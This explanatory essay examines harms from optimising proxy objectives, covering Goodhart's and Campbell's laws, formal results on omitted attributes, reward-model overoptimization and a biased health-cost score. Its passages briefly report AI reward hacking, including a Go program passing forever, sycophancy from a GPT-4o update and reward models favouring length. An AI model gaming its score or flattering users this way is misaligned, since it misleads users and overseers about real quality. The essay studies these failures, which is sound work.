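# Anticipating harms from proxy objectives before a system is released

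## What a proxy objective is and why harm is sought before release

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people build a system to increase or predict because the outcome they care about is hard to measure. For example, a school authority wants good teaching but measures test scores, and a video site wants contented viewers but measures the hours they watch. Most proxies are useful, and large organisations could hardly run without them. But a proxy leaves things out, and a system that optimises heavily for it can damage those things even when every part of the system works as designed.

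Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes a program that Starbucks used to allocate shifts across its stores according to predicted customer traffic. If the company's aim was well-run stores, that was the *intended goal*, the outcome the system should serve, which usually nobody can measure directly. The *proxy objective* was something close to the cost of staff hours, set against forecast demand. The program is an *optimising system*, one that selects outputs or adjusts itself to raise a score. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard, and over how many options, a system searches for a higher score. The program applies more of it than a manager with a pencil because it can compare thousands of rotas rather than a handful. Predictable hours and pay for the workers were the *omitted attribute*, something that matters to the intended goal but does not enter the proxy objective.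 Staff got constantly changing shifts, often at short notice, and their weekly hours swung dramatically. Starbucks had not taken its staff's needs into account, though Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause hardship.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the popular version

Economists and social scientists described this problem long before machine learning made it common. In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in circulation, defined more or less broadly) that had shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but not why the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

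The British economist Charles Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his account of the phrase's history, he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had made the same point slightly earlier, in a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that he presented in Hungary in May 1974. His law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, contractors in Texarkana gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were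 paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. In their defence, they argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which they had delivered. Campbell thought achievement tests might be good indicators so long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

Most people know a third version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart claimed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once somebody steers by the number, so a past correlation with an outcome is weak evidence of what will happen next. Campbell claimed that corruption grows as an indicator is used more, and that it affects the activity as well as the indicator. Strathern's version is tidier, but it reduces tendency and degree to a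 good measure turning bad, and it leaves out the effect on the activity, such as children learning answers instead of arithmetic. Campbell's law is therefore more useful for anticipating harm. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people have since stretched Goodhart's specific statement so widely that its meaning has perhaps become ambiguous.

### From a goal to new data

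Harm from a proxy objective builds up over several steps, and something different can go wrong at each one. Someone chooses a goal, a measure replaces it, a system optimises the measure, people feel the effects and adapt, and their behaviour becomes new data for the system.

The goal itself may be too narrow. If Starbucks wanted only to lower its labour costs, its measure fitted that goal fairly well, and improving the measure would not have helped the staff. An outsider usually cannot tell whether the measure or the goal was at fault.

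A measure can also fail to capture a good goal, often in ways that only someone who knows where the data come from would notice. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer that searched electronic medical records for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Among the strongest were accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records captured strokes only through billing codes, and a code appears only when a patient can afford care, finds the time to seek it and gets the right tests and diagnosis. The model was therefore largely picking out people who use a lot of health care.

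Measures also tend to favour short-term results. The American bank Wells Fargo treated cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, as a sign of a lasting customer relationship. Employees under intense pressure to raise cross-selling figures opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

Training a neural network means finding parameters θ that reduce a cost function J(θ), a single number that typically reflects how badly the model performs on its training data. As Thomas and Uminsky point out, the measure is therefore the target by definition, from the first step of training. A search for high scores can turn up options that score well for reasons unconnected with the goal. For example, at least 22 American states use essay-grading software that bases its marks mainly on features such as sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammatical agreement, and computer-generated gibberish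 with enough sophisticated words in it gets good marks. A strong search will find such essays even where a weak one might not. Researchers have described mathematically when further search begins to do net damage.

People adapt their behaviour once a metric affects their lives. Thomas and Uminsky draw on Bevan and Hood's study of the English health service in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, while others kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed reported being seen that quickly. Gaming a metric also hurts people who take no part in it. If one teacher inflates pupils' test scores, an honest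 successor appears to have made the class worse and may lose their job.

Last, the system shapes people's behaviour, and those who run it then treat data on that behaviour as evidence of what the world is like. Thomas and Uminsky stress that technology companies treat clicks and viewing time as preferences, although they collect both in settings designed to be addictive, where the design has already narrowed people's choices. They borrow the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's comparison to an automatic school cafeteria that loads a child's next plate with crisps because the child finished the last bag. Similarly, a store that is short of staff one Tuesday may sell less that day, and a scheduling forecast based on those sales would give it fewer staff the next Tuesday. Errors at this link are especially hard to spot because the new data agree with the system's predictions.

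Three kinds of system now in wide use rely on proxy objectives. Prediction scores rank people by an outcome that happens to be on record; one American health score used past spending in place of medical need. Feeds order posts and videos by predicted engagement. Assistants and agents learn from user ratings and automatic scores, and a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o showed how such training can produce flattery.

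### Neither malfunction nor misuse

A proxy failure can hurt people without either of the causes usually suspected when software does harm, a fault in the system or a person with bad intentions. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied more than 200 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and derived six mechanisms of harm from them. Her term for the mechanism at Starbucks is *integration harm*, in which a system works as intended, nobody attacks or misuses it, and its use in a particular setting does damage as a side effect. Her category is wider than proxy failure because it includes harms that don't come from pursuing a score. For example, Chicago's police adopted an acoustic gunshot detector that sent officers out on so many alerts that they reached emergency callers later.

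The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Engineers can correct a malfunction and security staff can shut out an attacker, but the scheduling program would have passed a test of whether it met its objective.

Hoffmann's figures can't be used to determine how common this kind of harm is. In a random sample of 200 incidents, she linked 89 to AI failures (errors, malfunctions and biased output), by far the largest group. But the database depends on journalism, and she expects it to under-represent integration harm, which is less spectacular than a fatal crash or a faked video. The database also omits slow harms that never take the form of a single incident.

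Harms from proxy objectives can also be hard to separate from bugs and from intended harms. Engineers call it *reward hacking* when a program raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In one re-creation of the Go program AlphaGo, the computer player learned to pass forever. It was pursuing its score with a legal move, although the result looks like a bug. On intention, Hoffmann describes a spectrum that runs from effects nobody could have foreseen, through negligence, to reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. She counts doubtful cases as unintentional because outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decision. What the makers could have known beforehand therefore matters for blame as well as prevention.

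### Thomas and Uminsky's remedies

Thomas and Uminsky argue that the efficiency with which AI optimises a metric is itself the problem, because it leads to gaming, short-sightedness and results far from the best available. They do not want to abolish metrics, and propose three remedies instead.

One way to reduce harm from a proxy objective is to use several metrics and avoid combining them into a single score. For example, the law firm Clifford Chance replaced billable hours as the basis for bonuses with seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Another is to combine numbers with qualitative accounts, because no one can know in advance everything users will experience, and therefore what to count. A third is to involve domain experts and the people a system will affect most early enough that they can help design the metrics.

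These remedies are sensible, but the paper gives less evidence for them than for the harms. It documents the harms with many cases, whereas for the remedies it gives examples of organisations that adopted them and no measurement of whether gaming fell afterwards. Campbell also expected multiple indicators to help, though he acknowledged that Ridgeway, an earlier writer on performance measures, doubted it. Using several measures is also technically awkward because a training process needs a single number to reduce. Somebody has to combine them into a weighted sum or keep them for the people who decide whether to release the system. Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some forms of the distortion are unavoidable, given what metrics are. If so, even a careful choice of measures leaves some harm to look for.

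### Collingridge's dilemma

The best time to look for harm from a proxy objective is before release. Afterwards, a failure is hard to notice because the figure operators use to judge the system is going up. The people harmed may have no way to report it, and the organisation grows used to the gains. Hoffmann concludes that reducing integration harm requires people to predict a system's effects before deployment and adjust the design accordingly.

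A system's effects are hardest to predict before it is released. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes it or will cause it, and they must still be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, too little is known to justify intervening, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have anticipated its effect on the air. Cars were everywhere by the time their effects were plain, decades later.

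Software can also become hard to change after release. A programmer can edit a ranking formula in an afternoon, but the code is only part of what has to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the difficulty of changing an established technology to constituencies: people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and some acquire an interest in keeping it. Advertisers, creators and sales teams can entrench a formula much as roads and suburbs entrenched the car.

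Collingridge thought it was hopeless to try to predict the consequences of new technologies. He advised developers to make decisions that they could correct quickly and cheaply, and to keep other options open. The philosopher Marvin Croy argues in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that the ability to correct mistakes costs money. No developer can spend the entire budget on it, and to decide how much to spend, the developer must estimate how bad the mistakes will be. Collingridge's advice therefore depends on the foresight he ruled out. Croy resolves this by treating foresight as a matter of degree. An electric car in 1990 was new, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908, because so much was already known about cars.

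Croy seems right about this, and the same is true of proxy objectives, where some links in the chain are easier to foresee than others. Before release, a team can ask whom the goal leaves out, find out how the records behind the measure came to exist, and search for high-scoring outputs that nobody would want. It is much harder to predict how nurses, teachers or viewers will adapt, although past targets in hospitals and schools offer some guidance. The team also cannot examine data that the system itself has shaped, because those data do not exist yet.

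## How raising a measure can damage what it leaves out

A measure can match its goal closely in past data and still fail once a system starts to push it up. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often occur together, but they are worth separating because each has its own warning sign, and an assessor can look for most of these signs before release.

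### Four variants of Goodhart's law

A *regressional* failure happens because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but some of the tallest candidates will play badly. In the simplest model, the measure is M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an unrelated error. If G and ξ both follow a normal distribution around zero with equal spread, people who score 10 on the measure will on average score only 5 on the goal. To spot the problem in advance, a club can give the candidates who rank highest on its measure a second test with different sources of error, such as a trial match, and see how much closer to the average their results are.

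An *extremal* failure happens when optimisation creates conditions in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. National income and well-being are a possible case. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) notes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so a doubling brings roughly the same benefit whether a country starts poor or rich. The material footprint of growth, including carbon emissions, rises in direct proportion to income. A rich country's government that judged the value of growth from poor countries' experience would overestimate the benefit and could miss the damage. The warning sign is that the system would choose options outside the data on which people checked the measure. *Embedded Agency* treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour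 can change sharply as a system is scaled up.

In a *causal* failure, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so directly raising the measure does not advance the goal. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's stroke study, for example, cutting colonoscopies would not have prevented strokes. A plausible common cause is a sign of this failure, and a small experiment that changes only the measure can confirm it.

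An *adversarial* failure requires someone whose aims differ from the designers'. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* recounts how, in 1902, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague offered a reward for every dead rat. Such a reward pays as much for a rat bred in a cage as for one caught in a sewer. To anticipate this kind of failure, an assessor should ask who gains from a higher score, and whether they have an easier way to raise it than doing what the designers wanted.

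A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the classification's "adversarial" category covers too much to be useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some force, since noise alone usually brings disappointment rather than damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation, M = G + ξ, and finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors follow a normal distribution. But when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are much more common, and the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. If hospitals' records had errors like that, an extremely high survival rate would probably reflect faulty records rather than exceptional doctors. An assessor therefore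 needs to know the size of the worst errors as well as the average error.

### Omitted attributes and a shared budget

A noisy measure need not make an omitted attribute worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) suggests that omitted attributes often do get worse because everything people value draws on the same limited resources.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" represents the state of the world as a list of L attributes, all of which people care about. True value U rises with each attribute. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and because C also rises with each attribute, the attributes can't all increase indefinitely. Each attribute has a lower bound. People give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, and the system moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

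If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. The argument applies to any optimiser that fully maximises the proxy score.

A small example shows how raising a measure can first help and then hurt. Let a be the number of patients a clinic sees and b the attention each patient gets, in arbitrary units. Both take staff time, so a + b cannot exceed 10. The proxy is a alone, while the true value is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of a or b adds less value than the one before.

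| Stage | a (the proxy) | b (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| Spare time goes to a | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| a takes time from b | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.56 |
| b almost gone | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The clinic starts with six units of idle time, so it can raise a from 2 to 8 by seeing more patients without reducing b, and true value doubles. After that there is no slack left, and each further unit of a takes a unit from b, which is now the scarcer and more valuable of the two. The clinic would do best at a = b = 5, with a value of 3.22, but a manager who watches only the proxy sees it rise from 2 to 8, 9.5 and 9.9, and can't tell that the clinic is moving away from that point. Early success is therefore poor evidence about what more optimisation will do, because the early gains may have come from slack.

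The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises the last rows of the table. Under two conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push true value down to or below any given level, however low. The first condition is that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. (Formally, for every value, the feasible states with at least that value form a compact set.) This tends to be true where attributes have diminishing returns or rising costs. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

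The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that these conditions capture what goes wrong. Lower bounds can keep people from ending up worse off. For example, if a rule stopped b from falling below 0.5, the clinic would finish at 1.56, which is still better than where it began. The compactness condition also excludes any value function with a floor, but surely a proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

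He proposes a different condition, *Actual Balance*. It holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimising the proxy to the end leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This version seems more useful to an assessor, who can ask whether any proxy score would make up for losing each omitted attribute. But like the original theorem, it applies only in the long run. Neither result shows at what point harm begins, because that depends on how the optimiser moves.

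Neth also distinguishes loss relative to the best achievable outcome from loss relative to the status quo. In the last row of the table, the clinic has lost 3.23 relative to the best case and 1.40 relative to its starting point. The first figure is the most it would be worth giving up to find and pursue the true goal instead of the proxy. The second is relevant to whether to release the system at all.

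### An optimiser that wastes nothing

The worst optimiser in this model could drastically reduce an omitted attribute for a negligible gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only safe choice with such a system is to switch it off immediately. They therefore consider an *efficient* optimiser, which reduces an omitted attribute only where doing so makes an increase in the proxy possible.

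An attribute's *sensitivity* is the extra true value it yields per unit of the shared resource. Efficiency guarantees that, close to the current state, any rise in the proxy also raises true value if the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities there, with no ties at the cut-off. In the clinic example the sensitivities are 1/a and 1/b. At a = 8 and b = 2 they are 0.125 and 0.5, so the right proxy at that point is b, the attention each patient gets. Raising b from there increases true value until a and b both reach 5.

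Successfully raising a good proxy can thus make it a bad one, so somebody has to keep replacing it. The guarantee also requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to react. Alternatively, the designers could require the system not to change the attributes that the proxy omits. With b fixed at 2, the clinic would stop at a = 8 and keep all of its gain.

Neth objects that both remedies require knowledge that people lacked in the first place. They left attributes out because they couldn't measure them, and now they must either measure how sensitive value is to each attribute or hold each one constant. He prefers a more modest rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a judgment about whether things are getting better or worse. The rule won't lead to the best outcome, and value may fall from the first step,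 but nobody has to be able to write down the true goal.

### Measuring the curve

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a curve of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. They optimised answers against one reward model's score, the proxy, and tracked a separate "gold" score that represented true quality. With enough optimisation, the gold score began to fall while the proxy kept rising. The gold score also came from a reward model rather than from people, so the experiment shows how two scores diverge in a real training process, but not what users would have thought of the answers.

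"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also discusses the four variants of Goodhart's law. For example, if informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimisation then yields longer answers that are no better. The experiments were not expected to show adversarial failures, because the models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and the paper warns that its scaling laws might break down for models that are. The experiments are therefore good evidence that true quality rises and then falls as a proxy is optimised, but much weaker evidence about where that peak would be for a more capable system.

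For a release decision, it would help to know the curve beforehand. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast its beginning from a small set of items that several people have rated. They model optimisation as a reweighting of existing outputs towards those with high proxy scores. Its strength, d, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new weights have moved from the old. For small d, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

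A√d + Bd.

The coefficient A reflects how well the proxy matches human ratings, and B reflects how the gain curves as high-scoring items come to dominate. When A is positive and B is negative, the gain is beginning to level off. Two proxies can have the same overall correlation with human ratings but different values of B, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether the gain is leveling off.

To test the method, Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients on 30% of the items in a dataset and predicted the gain on the remaining 70%, repeating the split 50 times. At d = 0.10, the average gain for rated summaries was 0.215 and the forecast missed by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 when they used A alone. For machine translations, which have a different rating scale, the gain was 0.852 and the error 0.085. Simpler statistical fits to the same data did about as well, so the repeated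 ratings probably matter more than the particular formula. Rating 300 items a second time takes only 300 extra judgements, and the forecast is available before anyone builds the larger pool of outputs.

The forecast covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it up to d = 0.10, but generating just two answers and keeping the one with the higher score typically takes d to between 0.17 and 0.19. When B is negative, the formula eventually turns downward, but they do not treat this as a prediction of collapse. When they trained a language model on the proxy, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have produced, as measured by a second reward model rather than human raters. A more basic limit is that the method forecasts only attributes that raters score, such as a summary's coherence, so it misses any attribute that the designers left out of both the proxy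 and the ratings.

### Agreement on a sample

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that if optimisation pressure is unlimited, a team cannot rule out disaster by checking that the proxy and the intended goal agree almost everywhere.

Their theorem concerns a bounded world in which states vary continuously, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. True value and the proxy are both continuous and range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The researchers draw states at random from a distribution with a probability density, and accept a proxy if the chance that it differs from true value by more than some tolerance is below some limit. However small they make the tolerance and the limit, there is a proxy that passes this test, yet optimising it drives true value to its minimum as optimisation power grows.

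The proof takes the true value function, finds its worst state, and adds a thin spike there so that the resulting proxy reaches its maximum at that point. If the spike is thin enough, random sampling will almost always miss it, but an optimiser that maximises the proxy will end up on it. A simpler example involves two trains and two railway switches, which together allow four outcomes, one of them a crash. A proxy can be right about three outcomes and still rate the crash highest. To rule this out, the check must allow fewer than one error in four, which means no errors. With twenty switches, there would be about a million outcomes to get right.

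The theorem establishes that such proxies exist, but not how common they are. Cross and colleagues say that the one in their proof is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people's values. They cannot assign a probability to this without knowing which proxies a training process tends to produce. The theorem therefore does little to suggest that any given system will fail, but it is a good reason not to treat 99.9% agreement on random cases as proof of safety, especially for a system that searches hard for unusual cases.

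Their other main result concerns proxies that omit nothing. For example, a restaurant agent may have accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and optimize for both. If it weighs them differently from the owner, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Such a proxy at least leads to a state where neither attribute can improve without worsening the other. But the owner may find some of those states terrible, and each of them can be reached by optimizing some proxy of this kind. Adding the missing attribute to a score is therefore not enough, since somebody also has to decide how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

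### When release changes the population

All of these checks use data from before the new system is running. A prediction that affects what it predicts is called *performative*. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) illustrates it with a lender that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. If the lender used a different model that offered some of these people cheaper loans, they could repay, and the relationship between applicants' characteristics and their defaults would change.

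Suppose that an outcome depends partly on the person's characteristics and partly on the prediction, whose effect has strength α. A team fits a new model to data gathered while an old model was in use, then tests it while a different model is making the decisions. With squared error, this change in the deployed model increases the new model's loss by α² times the average squared difference between the two deployed models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and those predictions typically differ by 20 percentage points, the new model's forecasts will typically be off by an additional 10 points. The extra loss disappears only if predictions don't affect outcomes or the two deployed models make identical predictions.

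Historical validation is less reliable the more a system changes how decisions are made. If its makers hope it will transform those decisions, a good historical correlation is weak evidence, even in an enormous dataset, because more data from earlier decisions doesn't show how people will fare under the new ones.

Some of this can be learned beforehand if the organisation has kept the right records. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that these must include the predictions themselves, as well as data on people and outcomes. Even then, if the old model always gave the same prediction to the same kind of person, nobody can in general separate the effect of the prediction from that of the person's characteristics. A little randomness in past predictions solves this problem. Their analysis covers only effects on outcomes, and excludes cases where people change their characteristics to get a better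 score.

### When a proxy is safe enough

Most measures in everyday use do not ruin what they stand for. Braganza makes the most direct case for tolerating them. He treats the proxy and the goal as two directions and uses the cosine of the angle between them to measure how much information the proxy carries. At 60° the cosine is 0.5, so effort aimed only at the proxy does half as much for the goal as effort aimed at the goal itself. At 90° it does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. He assumes that most proxies fall below 90°, in which case even people who care only about their score do some good.

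This may well be true of many proxies, but it is a presumption, not a finding. Braganza's model also leaves out side effects unrelated to either the proxy or the goal, such as changes in the competitors' leisure time, and counts as part of the goal only what the competitors know about. The attributes a proxy omits are often of these two kinds. For example, a hospital ranking could be a good proxy in his sense even if competing on it exhausts the nurses.

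Optimising a nearly correct proxy can still defeat almost all of the intended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy assigns a small reward to something that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose a job centre earns a little credit for each interview it arranges and a lot for each person it places in work. It can arrange interviews every day, but after each placement it has a long wait for the next one. The centre may then earn the most credit per month by arranging interviews forever and placing nobody.

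*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strong, harmful form of the law may apply to essentially any algorithm in a complex environment that the algorithm itself modifies. A model with one goal and one error term is limited support for such a broad claim. The claim is a reason to test for the problem in such environments, but not to assume it will occur.

A proxy can credibly be called safe enough if optimisation stays within the range where people have compared it with the goal, and if its largest errors are modest. The attributes it omits must either not compete with it for resources or have a minimum level that people could accept. The people being scored should have little reason to game the system, or their gaming should still involve doing something useful. The system's predictions should have little effect on the outcomes it predicts. Someone must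 also be able to notice a decline and stop the system. A program that reorders printer paper for an office meets nearly all of these conditions, while a nationwide score that decides who gets a loan meets few of them, however well it correlates with past repayment.

### Questions for an assessor

The theory gives no general formula for the point at which a proxy turns harmful, but it does suggest what to ask before release:

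- Which attributes that people value are missing from the proxy, and which of them use the same money, time or attention as the ones it includes?
- How much slack is there now, and what will the system take from once that is gone?
- How low could each missing attribute fall, and would any score make up for it?
- If the proxy combines several attributes, who chose the weights, and what would the system give up at the extremes?
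- How hard will the system search compared with the conditions under which anyone checked the proxy, and what do its very highest-scoring options look like?
- Does the proxy produce the goal, or do both come from something else?
- Who benefits from a higher score, and what is the cheapest way for them to get one?
- Will the system's outputs change the outcomes it predicts, and did anyone record the predictions that were in force when the historical data were collected?
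- Who would notice that things were getting worse while the proxy was still rising, and could they stop the system in time?

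## Prediction scores trained on a convenient label

A prediction score can do harm on its first day in use, before anyone has gamed it or its outputs have altered the data. The harm comes from the *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train a system to predict, which is often a proxy for an outcome that nobody recorded. If the label understates that outcome more for some people than for others, the score will too, and a larger dataset or a better model won't fix this.

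### A health score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the classic case, a commercial score that helped American health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

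Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients whom the scheme would help most. Those patients are hard to identify because the hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the help. Health systems instead assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and the developers measured need by a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The program predicted those costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and spending. The developers deliberately excluded race.

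Cost was the standard choice of label. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used programs by how accurately they predicted cost. Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, explained in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is attractive because it summarises a person's health needs efficiently, is included in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

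The researchers had the program's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders seldom get. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment, and it asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th percentile.

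At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients, an average of 4.8 active conditions compared with 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. Based on figures from earlier studies, the difference in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

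To show how this gap affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without it. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures measure the disparity better than they predict what a fairer score would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, and never brought in sicker White patients from below the threshold.

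Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% expected from a random draw of patients with the same scores. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each score band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

### Calibrated on cost but not on health

The researchers tested the score for *calibration*, which asks whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score, Y the outcome, and W and B stand for White and Black patients, the test is

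E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

at every value of R, where E means the average. The result depends on what Y is. When Y was cost, the score roughly passed. At the median score, Black patients' costs the following year were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. When Y was health, the score failed badly.

Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Some insured patients still struggle to get care because they lack transport, can't leave work or have nobody to mind their children. The researchers also point to discrimination by doctors and to Black patients' lower trust in the health system. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists and higher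 for emergency visits and dialysis.

A simplified calculation shows why better prediction could not have fixed this. Suppose that each chronic condition adds k dollars to a patient's expected costs, and that Black patients cost δ dollars less at any given level of illness. Let H be the average number of conditions at some score. If the score is calibrated on cost, the two groups have equal expected costs at that score, so

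kH(W) = kH(B) − δ, and therefore H(B) − H(W) = δ/k.

If δ is $1,801 and k is, say, $3,000, Black patients would have 0.6 more conditions than White patients with the same score. The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy, so even a model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would produce this gap. Leaving race out of the inputs would not close it.

### What a different label changed

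Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors that differed only in their label. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows what share of each outcome the patients in each predictor's top 3% accounted for, and what proportion of those patients were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
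|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors are accurate enough by the usual standards that a developer could have defended any of them. But the proportion of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with one label as with another. The table also undermines the financial case for using total costs. Care management works mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and it increases some other spending, such as on primary care. The costs it could save are therefore the avoidable ones, and the predictor trained on total costs was hardly better at predicting those than the one trained on illness.

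The researchers then contacted the program's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

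Little except the label had changed, so this is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity. It is weaker evidence that the new score identifies the right patients, because the teams used chronic conditions to measure the improvement, and these are probably close to the health component of the new label. The retraining also did not test the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the scheme. Some may be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

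### How teams arrive at a label

*Problem formulation* is the work of turning a vague aim into a variable that a system can predict. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied this work during six months of fieldwork at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The manager of the project they studied wanted to improve the quality of these "leads".

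The staff agreed that a good lead was one that brought a dealer business, meaning a person the dealer would finance. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads and only as ranges. Market analysis suggested that applicants with a score above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team came to measure "quality" by predicting whether a person's score was above that threshold. The model was barely better than chance for people near the threshold, and the company halted the project.

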